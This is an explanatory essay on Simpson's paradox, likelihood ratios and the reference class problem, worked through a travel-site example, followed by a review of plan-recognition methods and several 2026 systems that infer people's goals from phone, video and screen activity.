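| | Trip planners who opened the price page | One-night bookers who opened it | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 240 of 800 (30%) | 40 of 200 (20%) | 1.5 |
| Weekends | 160 of 200 (80%) | 560 of 800 (70%) | 1.14 |
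| All visits | 400 of 1,000 (40%) | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 0.67 |

Visitors who open the page are more likely than those who don't to be planning a long trip, both on weekdays and at weekends, but less likely in the pooled data. The within-group effect is +10 percentage points, however weekdays and weekends are weighted. The mix effect is −30 points, because everyone opens the page more often at weekends, when people planning long trips seldom visit.

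### The day is evidence too

The day of the visit has a likelihood ratio of its own. A weekday visit is four times as probable for a trip planner (80% against 20%), and a weekend visit is a quarter as probable. To combine the two pieces of evidence, the site multiplies the day's ratio by the action's ratio on that day:

Weekday: 4 × 1.5 = 6

Weekend: 0.25 × 1.14 = 0.29

Starting from even odds, the chance of a long trip is then:

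| Day | Before the visitor opens the page | After |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown | 50% | 40% |
| Weekday | 80% | 86% |
| Weekend | 20% | 22% |

The top row is correct for someone who doesn't know the day. Of the 1,000 visits in which someone opened the page, 720 took place at a weekend, so opening it suggests a weekend visit, and most weekend visitors want a single night. The 40% is also the average of what the site would conclude on learning the day:

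0.28 × 86% + 0.72 × 22% = 40%

A site that already knows the day doesn't need this indirect clue about it. If the site multiplied the weekday ratio of 4 by the pooled ratio of 0.67, it would get 2.67, or a 73% chance of a long trip. The action would lower the site's estimate from 80% when it should raise it to 86%. Similarly, when a user takes two actions in a row, the site has to use a ratio for the second that accounts for the first.

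### Total evidence and the reference class

An estimate should use everything relevant that the person making it knows, a rule philosophers call the principle of total evidence. If the site guesses the more likely goal for each of the 2,000 visits, it is right 60% of the time using only the action and 80% of the time using only the day. Using both, it is still right 80% of the time, because the action never changes the best guess once the day is known. Adding the action does make the probabilities more accurate, which matters if the site is deciding whether an offer is worth its cost.

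The principle of total evidence is harder to follow when the site knows many things about a visitor. Someone may be a weekday visitor, a tablet user, a Norwegian and a person who arrived from a hotel advertisement, and each of these groups may have a different ratio. The reference class problem is the question of which group's figures to apply to an individual. Following the principle means using the group that matches the visitor in every known respect, but that group may contain hardly anyone.

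The 1,000 weekday visits give a ratio of 1.5, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.1 to 2.0. If 100 of those visits came from tablets, and 24 of the 80 trip planners and 4 of the 20 one-night bookers in that group opened the page, the ratio for tablets would also be 1.5. But the interval would be about 0.6 to 3.8, which includes 1, so the site's owners couldn't tell from the tablet visits whether opening the page is evidence for or against a long trip.

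The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. Statisticians often compromise by pulling a small group's estimate towards that of a larger group, more strongly when the small group has less data. The choice of larger group still matters. An estimate for weekday tablet users should move towards the ratio for all weekday visitors (1.5), not the ratio for all visitors (0.67). The analyst may also not know which characteristics matter, a problem that *Single-Subject Research in Psychiatry* raises about dividing patients into subgroups.

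An analyst estimating a causal effect must sometimes leave out a known variable. Suppose the site wants to know how planning a long trip, rather than a single night, affects people's chance of opening the price page. If the goal influences which day they visit, the day is a mediator and should not be held fixed. If nothing influences both the goal and whether they open the page, the pooled difference of −20 points is the correct estimate. But the same analyst should use the day when guessing the goal of someone who visits on a Tuesday.

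Even a collider can help infer a person's goal. In the shop where only review readers and people ready to buy opened accounts, an account holder who had not read reviews must have been ready to buy.

Simpson's 52 patients show the same contrast. If sex is the only confounder, a doctor should give the treatment even to a patient whose sex is unknown. But an insurer who learns only that one of these patients received the treatment should estimate a 50% chance of recovery, the same as for an untreated patient.

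### Evidence given the day and evidence joined with it

On the travel site, opening the price page is evidence that a user wants a long trip when the day is known to be a weekday, and also when it is known to be a weekend. But when the day is unknown, opening the page is not evidence that the user wants a long trip, even though the day must be one or the other.

In 2017 Branden Fitelson, whose account of the paradox differs from Pearl's, explained the temptation by distinguishing evidence given a background from evidence joined with it. If the background is the day and the evidence is a user's action, the first is how much the action changes the probability of a goal when the day is already known. The second is how much the day and the action together change that probability from its value before either was known.

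| | Given the day | Joined with the day |
|---|---|---|
| Opening the page on a weekday | 80% to 86%, for a long trip | 50% to 86%, for a long trip |
| Opening the page at a weekend | 20% to 22%, for a long trip | 50% to 22%, against |

The chance of a long trip after someone opens the page is an average of the two figures in the right-hand column. If both were above 50%, that average would be too, and a reversal would be impossible. The left-hand column doesn't rule out a reversal, because its two rows have different starting points.

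Fitelson suggests that people confuse the two readings because they sound alike. "If it is a weekend, opening the page makes a long trip more likely" is true, but "opening the page at a weekend makes a long trip more likely" is false if the comparison is with an average visitor. Anyone who mistakes the first for the second will think the reversal breaks a rule that has no exceptions.

He also separates evidence that raises a probability from evidence that leaves it high. Only the first kind can reverse. Suppose the site shows an offer whenever the chance of a long trip is above 20%. For visitors who open the price page, that chance is 86% on weekdays and 22% at weekends, so they qualify on both. They must therefore also qualify when the day is unknown, and the chance is then 40%.

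Fitelson's account doesn't mention causes, and it covers cases in which the supposed cause influences the grouping, as a visitor's goal may influence the day they visit. It also identifies a sound rule that people could be misapplying, which the purely arithmetic explanation does not. But it is a conjecture about how people understand sentences, and Fitelson accepts that causal beliefs may also play a part. Researchers could test it by showing two groups the same figures, using one of the two wordings for each group, and comparing how much the reversal surprises them.

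### Trends across people and within one person

Even a well-chosen group rate may not be the rate for any member of the group. In an example from MATILDA's *Ecological fallacy*, an online article on research methods, about 1% of teenagers report a panic attack in the past two weeks. Each teenager may have a 1% chance of an attack in any fortnight, or a few may have attacks often and most never. A second survey of the same teenagers would help distinguish these cases. If they all had the same independent chance, only about 1% of those who reported an attack the first time would report one again.

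A trend across a group can also differ from the trend within each person. *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research* (Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus, 2018) cites an example from the methodologist Ellen Hamaker. People who type faster make fewer mistakes, because experienced typists are quicker and more accurate. But each typist makes more mistakes when typing faster than usual. *Simpson's paradox in psychological science* describes the same pattern in psychological tests, where faster people tend to be more accurate, but each person is less accurate when hurrying.

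Hamaker and Hoekstra (2025) explain in *Intra-individual versus inter-individual correlation* that the two trends differ because each compares a measurement with a different average. Suppose a regular visitor to the travel site usually opens 12 price pages a week, while the average visitor opens three. A week in which this person opens eight is a low value in a correlation over that person's weeks, but a high value in a correlation across all visitors in that week.

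Hamaker, in *cross sectional correlation*, gives a formula that connects the levels. In slightly different notation, the correlation across people at one moment is

r = √(b₁·b₂) · r(between) + √((1 − b₁)·(1 − b₂)) · r(within)

Here b₁ and b₂ are the shares of each variable's variation that come from lasting differences between people. The between-person correlation uses people's long-run averages, and the within-person correlation uses each person's departures from their own averages.

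Suppose typing speed and mistakes have a correlation of −0.6 between people and +0.5 within each person. In a group that includes both beginners and professionals, lasting differences between people might account for 80% of the variation in each variable. A researcher who tested everyone once would then find a correlation of 0.8 × (−0.6) + 0.2 × 0.5, or −0.38. In a group with more similar skills, where that share is 30%, the correlation would be +0.17. The two groups would give opposite signs even though typing faster affected everyone in the same way.

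### How far individuals differ from the group

Group results hold for each individual if the process is ergodic, meaning that the same statistical description fits every person and stays the same over time. *Simpson's paradox in psychological science* calls this a very strict requirement and gives an example of a correlation that changes with age. Among 307 children aged 7 to 18, the thickness of the cortex had no overall correlation with intelligence, but the correlation was negative in early childhood and about +0.3 in late childhood.

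Fisher and colleagues tested how well group results describe individuals, using six existing datasets with 63 to 535 participants in the individual analyses. The participants, many of whom had a psychiatric diagnosis, had rated their moods repeatedly or had their heartbeat recorded. Because each dataset covered multiple people on multiple occasions, the researchers could correlate two variables either over time within one person or across people on one occasion.

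| Variables | Average correlation across people | Average correlation within a person | Standard deviation of the within-person correlations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depressed mood and loss of pleasure | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| Depressed mood and worry | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| Fear and avoidance | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Positive and negative mood, low arousal | −0.66 | −0.46 | 0.21 |
| Positive and negative mood, high arousal | −0.43 | −0.39 | 0.22 |

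Fisher and colleagues judged that the averages agreed in four of their nine comparisons and disagreed in five. None of the nine changed sign, so these data contain no reversal on average. But individuals varied widely, with correlations between depressed mood and worry ranging from −0.11 to 0.89. All the correlations between fear and avoidance across people were positive, but *Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science* reports that a few individuals had a negative one, so they apparently avoided things less when they were more afraid.

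The study's most striking claim is weaker. Correlations varied two to four times as much from person to person as from one occasion to the next, and Fisher and colleagues conclude that group studies overstate their accuracy about individuals. But the correlation for each occasion is calculated across the same people, so the variation between occasions mainly reflects the limited sample size and changes over time, not how much people differ. With more participants, this variation would shrink and the ratio would grow, even though no individual had changed.

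The differences between individuals are too large to dismiss as noise. With about 130 ratings per person, chance alone would make the correlation between depressed mood and worry vary from person to person with a standard deviation of roughly 0.07, or somewhat more because successive ratings resemble each other. The observed standard deviation was 0.22, and it was still 0.21 after the researchers removed the influence of earlier ratings.

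In the published letter *Ergodicity is sufficient but not necessary for group-to-individual generalizability*, Adolf and Fried object to the claim that group findings apply to individuals only if a process is ergodic. They argue that it can be enough to account for how people differ or change, which they call conditional equivalence. Among typists of equal skill, for example, those who type faster on a given day should make more mistakes, just as each of them does when speeding up. Random assignment can also help, because it lets researchers estimate a treatment's effect for the average person if that effect is stable over time. They add that effects within a day can differ from effects between days, so mixing the two can misrepresent both.

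This is a fair correction, and Fisher and colleagues had briefly acknowledged the point. But the researcher has to know which differences to account for, and this is the reference class problem again. *Reply to Hamaker and Ryan* (Fisher, Jeronimus and Medaglia, 2019), which responds to separate critics, discusses how correlations across people vary over time within a sample. This is closer to what the variation between rows measures, but that variation still doesn't measure differences between individuals.

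### A regular visitor to the travel site

The same gap can affect the travel site's weekday ratio of 1.5, because the trip planners and one-night bookers it compares may be different people. Suppose that people who are careful with money make 80% of the trip planners' weekday visits and 20% of the one-night bookers' weekday visits.

| Weekday visits | Open the price page when planning a trip | Open it when booking one night | Likelihood ratio |
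|---|---|---|---|
| Careful visitors | 35% | 40% | 0.88 |
| Other visitors | 10% | 15% | 0.67 |
| All | 30% | 20% | 1.5 |

If everyone in each group behaves alike, every visitor is less likely to open the page when planning a long trip. But when an unknown visitor opens it on a weekday, that is still evidence of a long trip, because people who open the page are more likely to be careful, and careful people make most of the visits to plan long trips. If a regular visitor is already known to be careful, opening the page is slight evidence against a long trip.

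With enough history, the site could use the visitor's own past visits as the reference class. But it would need to know the goal of each visit, and it would have very little data. Suppose a visitor opened the price page on three of five visits to plan a trip and on two of five visits to book a single night. The ratio of the two rates is 1.5, with a rough 95% interval from 0.4 to 5.4.

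## Reading a sequence of actions as part of a longer plan

A visit to the travel site may be one step in a plan that began weeks earlier, and the same click can mean different things depending on the steps around it. So far, the site has treated each click as a separate clue about a visitor's goal. Plan recognition is the task of inferring people's goals and plans from a sequence of their actions.

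### The man at the pump

In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe imagines a man moving his arm up and down. By doing so, he is working a pump, refilling a house's water supply and, because the water contains poison, poisoning the people who live there. Anscombe concludes that he is performing one action, which can be described in several ways.

Asking "Why?" puts these descriptions in order, according to *Intention* in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The man moves his arm because he is pumping water, and he pumps because he is refilling the supply. The philosopher Elijah Millgram compares these increasingly broad actions to Russian dolls, and extends the series to the change of government the man wants to bring about.

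Some true descriptions don't belong in the series. In an example from the University of Notre Dame's *Anscombe's Intention*, a man knows that he is sawing a plank but not that his saw is squeaking, so he isn't making the noise intentionally.

A website's log records the equivalent of the arm movements, and an analyst has to infer the user's intent. More of the same data may not help. A caretaker who didn't know about the poison would pump in exactly the same way as the poisoner, so watching the handle for longer would not tell them apart.

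The two men's reactions to news might show what each intends. Anscombe argues that people can't be doing one thing in order to bring about another if they accept that it won't work. If both men hear that the family has moved out, the poisoner has no reason to go on pumping, while the caretaker may still want a full tank. Similarly, if a visitor to the travel site loses interest in a city on learning that its music festival is off, the festival was probably the reason for the trip.

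### Plan libraries

In 1986 the computer scientists Henry Kautz and James Allen published an early general method for plan recognition. It relies on a plan library, a catalogue of goals and the steps that lead to each. A program using the library

1. finds every plan that contains the first observed action,
2. does the same for each later action, and
3. looks for the smallest set of plans that accounts for all the actions.

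Suppose the library covers breakfast, lunch and dinner. Taking bread from the cupboard fits both breakfast and lunch. If the person then takes out cereal, which appears only under breakfast, a single plan explains both actions, so the program chooses breakfast over a combination of two meals.

The method is easy to follow, but it can recognise only the plans in its library. It also has trouble with people who pursue two goals at once. For example, a traveller may choose a flight with a long stopover to see a friend on the way to a conference, and this flight may not appear in the plan for visiting friends or the one for attending conferences.

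### Inverse planning

A program can avoid the need for a library by working out for itself how someone would pursue each goal. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, proposed this as an account of how people understand one another. Ordinary planning starts with a goal and looks for actions that achieve it. Inverse planning starts with the actions and asks which goal would have made them sensible:

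P(goal | actions, surroundings) ∝ P(actions | goal, surroundings) × P(goal)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The last factor is the probability of the goal before anyone has seen the actions. To calculate the factor before it, Baker and colleagues used simple mazes:

1. They gave each move a cost. A step north, south, east or west costs 1, a diagonal step costs √2, and standing still costs 1. The costs stop when the agent, the moving figure in the maze, reaches its goal.
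2. For every possible goal, a program finds the cheapest way to reach it from each position.
3. The program assumes that the agent usually takes the cheapest option but sometimes takes a worse one. This gives every move a probability under every goal.
4. It combines the probabilities of the observed moves with the initial probability of each goal.

The third step matters because people make mistakes and take detours. Without it, a single wasteful move would rule out the true goal.

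Baker and colleagues also considered what kinds of goal people attribute to others. They describe a woman who is walking down the street, stops, turns round and runs the other way. She may be behaving erratically on the way to where she was always going, she may have changed her mind, or she may have finished an errand, such as posting a letter, and be hurrying to the next one. They built a model for each explanation: one with a single fixed goal, one in which the goal can change, and one with subgoals on the way to a final goal. They also tested a simple rule based only on the direction of movement.

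In three experiments, people watched animations of an agent moving through a maze. They judged its goal while it was still moving, judged afterwards what its goal had been at an earlier point, or predicted what it would do next. Baker and colleagues report that their models predicted these judgements with "surprising quantitative accuracy", and they conclude that people are flexible about the kind of goal they attribute.

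The experiments are good evidence about how people interpret others in a simple setting, where everyone can see the whole maze and all the possible goals. But a model can closely match observers' judgments even when those judgments are wrong, so the experiments don't show how often inverse planning would identify a real person's goal.

### Comparing the cost of two routes

The approach of Baker and colleagues requires a value for every action in every situation under every goal, which becomes impractical in large problems. Ramírez and Geffner (2010), in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, need only two calculations per goal. They use a planner, a program that looks for the cheapest sequence of actions that achieves a goal. For each goal G and observed actions O, the planner finds

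- c(G, O), the lowest cost of reaching G with a plan that includes the observed actions in order, and
- c(G, not O), the lowest cost of reaching G with a plan that does not.

The difference between them gives the probability of the observed actions under that goal:

Δ = c(G, O) − c(G, not O)

P(O | G) = 1 / (1 + e^(βΔ))

The constant β is larger for people who stick more closely to the lowest-cost plan. If Δ is negative, avoiding the observed actions would have raised the plan's cost, so those actions are likely given the goal. If Δ is zero, the person could just as easily have done something else, and the formula gives 50%. Bayes' rule then turns these figures into a probability for each goal.

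Suppose a walker on a grid can step up, down, left or right at a cost of 1. Three cafés are all three rows above the starting point. One is straight ahead, one is two columns to the left and one is two columns to the right. The walker's first step is up. With β set to 1 and all three cafés equally likely at the start, the calculation is:

| Café | Cheapest route with this step | Cheapest route without it | Δ | P(O given G) | Chance of this café |
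|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 5 | 5 | 0 | 50% | 27% |
| Straight ahead | 3 | 5 | −2 | 88% | 47% |
| Right | 5 | 5 | 0 | 50% | 27% |

The step up is on a shortest route to each of the three cafés, so a method based only on efficiency would rate them equally likely. The café straight ahead is the most likely destination because someone going there would have needed a detour to avoid that step.

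The formula uses only the shortest plan of each kind and doesn't account for how many plans there are. Six of the ten shortest routes to the left-hand café begin with a step up, so a walker who chose among them at random would start that way 60% of the time, not 50%. Ramírez and Geffner acknowledge this approximation. They also assume that the result of every action is certain and that both the person and the observer know the starting situation. Neither assumption is safe on a website, where a visitor may click through four pages because the right link is hard to find.

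### Why counting actions separately misleads

Plan recognition methods look at whole sequences because actions that each suggest one goal can together suggest another. Suppose visitors with goal A are planning a trip and need to look at both flights and hotels, and 40% check flights first while 60% check hotels first. Visitors with goal B are browsing, and each of their two steps is equally likely to be flights or hotels, whatever they did before. Checking flights first is more likely under goal B (50% against 40%), and so is checking hotels second, but the full sequence of flights then hotels is more likely under goal A (40% against 25%).

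A visitor checks flights first and hotels second:

| Observation | Probability under A | Probability under B | Likelihood ratio, A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flights first | 40% | 50% | 0.8 |
| Hotels second | 40% | 50% | 0.8 |
| Flights, then hotels | 40% | 25% | 1.6 |

Each action on its own is evidence for browsing, but the two together are evidence for planning a trip. If the two goals were equally likely at the start, the chance that the user is planning a trip is 62% after both actions. A site that multiplied the separate ratios for the two actions would get 0.64 and put the chance at 39%.

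The mistake is in the second ratio. After checking flights, a visitor with goal A always checks hotels next, while a visitor with goal B does so half of the time. The correct second ratio is therefore 2, and 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. Counting page views would not help either, because visitors with each goal open one flight page and one hotel page on average.

This happens because the steps are dependent, with the first step determining the second under goal A. It is not a strict Simpson reversal, since the calculation does not combine any groups.

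### Pooling over the stages of a plan

A strict reversal can occur when an analyst combines different stages of a plan. Suppose some of a shop's customers are furnishing a flat and others want a single lamp. Suppose also that the shop knows the customer's goal in each of 2,000 sessions and records whether the customer opened the delivery page.

| Stage | Furnishing a flat | Buying a lamp | Likelihood ratio |
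|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing products | 180 of 900 (20%) | 30 of 300 (10%) | 2 |
| Ready to order | 90 of 100 (90%) | 560 of 700 (80%) | 1.13 |
| All sessions | 270 of 1,000 (27%) | 590 of 1,000 (59%) | 0.46 |

At both stages, opening the delivery page is evidence that the customer is furnishing a flat, but in the pooled data it is evidence that the customer is buying a lamp. The within-group effect of +10 percentage points is outweighed by a mix effect of −42 points. The mix effect is negative because customers open the page far more often when they are ready to order, and those furnishing a flat spend 90% of their sessions comparing products.

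The arithmetic is the same as in the weekday reversal, but the mix effect here has a more general cause. A long plan usually involves more preparation than a short one, so more of its sessions come at stages where people seldom take the final steps. An analyst who uses pooled ratios may therefore underestimate how many people are partway through a long plan.

The log records the day of the week but not the stage, which the shop could infer from what a customer has already done, such as putting items in the basket.

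### Mistakes in both directions

An analyst can miss a plan by reading actions one at a time, but looking for plans can also lead the analyst to see one that isn't there or pick the wrong one.

Many plans begin with the same actions. In one of Ramírez and Geffner's examples, someone walks to one of six places on a grid by a slightly indirect route. Their method favours three wrong places for the first three steps and two wrong ones after the seventh. The right one stands out only after the eleventh. In another test, someone spells one of 20 possible words with blocks. After a tenth of the actions, an average of six words tied as the most likely, and the right one was always among them. With a faster planner that stopped at the first plan it found, the method never ranked the right word first at that point. These tests were easier than real life because the list of possible goals always included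 the right one. If a person's real goal is missing, the method still divides 100% of the probability among the others.

People also change their plans. A model that assumes a fixed goal treats any change of direction as a mistake. If the goal can instead change at any moment, almost any behaviour fits some series of short-lived goals, and earlier actions become much weaker evidence about the current one. Even if a model infers someone's goal correctly, they may not achieve it. If a fifth of the remaining people give up at each of five steps, about a third complete the plan.

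Not every action belongs to a regular pattern. *PersonalAlign* (Lyu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed two months of phone records from 91 people. For most of them, one-off intents were the most common kind, and some had no identifiable routine. A one-off action can still be part of a plan, because some plans, such as furnishing a flat, are rarely repeated. But past behaviour is little help in recognising a plan that someone is carrying out for the first time.

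Analysts can easily overestimate the chance that a visitor has a rare goal. Suppose one visitor in 1,000 has a certain goal, and 80% of these visitors follow a particular pattern of behaviour, compared with 4% of everyone else. Among a million visitors, 800 people with the goal follow the pattern, and so do 39,960 people without it. A visitor who follows the pattern has about a 2% chance of having the goal. An analyst who considered only the 20-to-1 ratio between the two rates, and ignored how rare the goal is, would put that chance at 95%.

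More evidence can overcome a low starting probability. A second independent observation of the same strength would raise the chance to 29%, and a third to 89%. But steps in a plan are rarely independent. Someone who searches for a subject will probably read about it next, whatever their goal, so the reading adds little evidence about that goal. A 2% chance may still justify a low-stakes response, such as showing a visitor a useful link, but it would hardly justify closing their account.

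### Systems that infer goals from recorded activity

Recent systems use language models to propose goals in words, so nobody has to list them in advance. Four studies from 2026 cover goals ranging from single tasks on a phone to a person's long-term aims in life.

*Act2Intention* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses phone records from 90 people, who briefly wrote down their intention when they switched apps. Most of these intentions, such as ordering a particular coffee, are for a single session and are not long-term goals. The system divides a stream of taps and swipes into separate tasks, describes the intention behind each one, predicts the next intention and carries it out. Most of the 72,511 intentions in the dataset are synthetic, but the researchers tested the system only on real ones.

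After training on these data, the best models found the boundaries between tasks perfectly. This may have been fairly easy, because a new task often starts with a change of app. The models' descriptions of the intentions scored only about 0.5 for similarity to the participants' own descriptions, where 1 means the same meaning. Yan and colleagues found that most low scores came from vague or incomplete descriptions, not from complete misunderstandings. Predicting the next intention was harder, and the best model chose the right category 54% of the time.

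The system succeeded in at most 22.7% of tasks when it had to predict a person's intention and then carry it out on a simulated phone. When it was given the person's real intention, it still succeeded in only 47.6%. Wrong predictions therefore roughly halved its success rate. The underlying models are small and date from around 2024 and 2025, so current ones may well do better.

*SERUM* (Phu, de Langis and colleagues, 2026) used 61 first-person YouTube videos of people coding, cooking, doing physical work and going about their day. Its system labels the action in a frame taken every five seconds, infers intents from those labels, and then uses the intents to revise the labels. It repeats this for 12 passes. For example, "looking at a phone" may become "checking map directions" once the system infers that the person is trying to get somewhere. Without the intent passes, it labelled more than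 90% of the coding frames simply as typing. The method can make descriptions more informative, but a wrong guess about intent could also distort the action labels that seem to support it.

Five colleagues from the researchers' laboratory checked 180 labels, and a majority judged 88.3% of them accurate. They rated intents as accurate slightly more often than actions (90% against 86.7%), even though an intent is harder to see in a video. This suggests they were partly judging whether an intent was plausible. The system predicted the next intent correctly 58.2% of the time, only slightly better than the 53.4% achieved by always guessing the most common one. For videos of daily life, its accuracy was only 30%.

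In *Behavior Latticing*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to infer people's motivations from at least four days of computer use. Their system turns screenshots into observations, combines each day's observations into insights, and then combines insights from different days. One observation can support several insights. For example, the system linked one participant's habits of checking Instagram likes, programming rankings and other people's salaries, and inferred that he judged himself by comparison with others.

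Nine people rated these insights and the more factual statements from an earlier method on a scale from −3 to +3. The insights scored much higher for revealing something important about the person (1.17 against −0.37), but lower for accuracy (1.30 against 1.72). Zhao and colleagues conclude that the insights are deeper without being less accurate, because the difference in accuracy was not statistically significant. With only nine people, though, a real loss of accuracy could easily fail to reach significance. Some loss would be unsurprising, because the same actions usually fit several motives.

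In a second test with 12 other people, the researchers used the insights to guide an AI assistant. Participants rated its proposals as better at meeting their underlying needs than those of an assistant that knew only about the task (4.60 against 3.84 on a scale from 1 to 7), and found both equally useful in the moment. But some of the insights were wrong or misleading. One described the time a participant spent cooking with friends as a problem for his research. Others gave a distorted picture of a student because the system had observed her only during spring break.

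*What Are You Really Trying to Do?* (Sapkota, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) covers the longest-term goals. Its system, Tempo, builds a series of descriptions much like Anscombe's. It groups single operations, such as searching for a video, into actions, actions into activities, and activities into strivings, which are aims a person keeps returning to. Before Tempo starts, participants answer 12 questions about their lives, including their roles, routines and sources of stress, but not their goals.

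Fourteen people let Tempo record their screens for a week, and they rated 80% of the strivings it inferred positively for accuracy. Simpler versions each scored 79%. The 12 questions mainly helped Tempo find strivings that matched people's priorities, and the levels of description helped it produce a set that represented the person better as a whole.

The questions also caused errors, because Tempo sometimes gave the answers too much weight. One participant had to point out that they were not about to become a software engineer. The system also merged unrelated activities, overrepresented work and captured too little of people's lives away from the computer. Being watched also changed some participants' behaviour. One worked harder than usual, and another blocked WhatsApp. A system that treats such a week as typical may infer the goals people would like to have.

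### What it changes to ask the person

In the SERUM study, nobody asked the people in the videos what they were trying to do, so the colleagues could judge only plausibility, like the annotators of the Amazon shopping sessions. Zhao et al. ran a better test by asking the people they had observed, but these participants could only rate the insights. Their ratings did not correct the system, so a mistaken insight could keep influencing its proposals.

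Act2Intention is designed to act on a predicted intention only after the user confirms it. This should stop many wrong guesses from doing harm, although Yan and colleagues have not yet tested it with users. Confirmation is less useful as evidence that the prediction was right, because someone who accepts an offer to order coffee may not have thought of coffee until the phone suggested it.

Tempo gives people the most control. They can reword a striving, remove it, merge it with another or move the activities that support it, and all later inferences must be consistent with these changes. In one case, Tempo inferred from messages about administrative work that one of the researchers wanted to build a professional community. When the researcher removed that activity, the system reassigned the messages and merged two strivings into one. A correction like this can supply a goal missing from the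 system's list, which reweighting the list can't do. But the study included only one editing session, so it doesn't show whether corrections make later inferences more accurate.

People can also agree too readily. Sapkota and colleagues report that several participants accepted strivings without looking at the evidence because they found them flattering or reassuring. They compare this to the Barnum effect, the tendency to see vague personality descriptions as uniquely true of oneself. Suppose people accept 95% of correct descriptions but also 50% of incorrect ones. Their agreement then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.9, which would raise the probability that a description is correct from 50% to 66%. Researchers could measure how readily people agree by mixing in strivings inferred for other participants and counting how often people accept them.

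Sometimes people don't know the answer. One of Tempo's users could tell that a striving was wrong but not what should replace it, and wanted the system to suggest alternatives. Others may know and prefer not to say. If someone asked the man at the pump what he was doing, he could truthfully reply that he was refilling the water supply.
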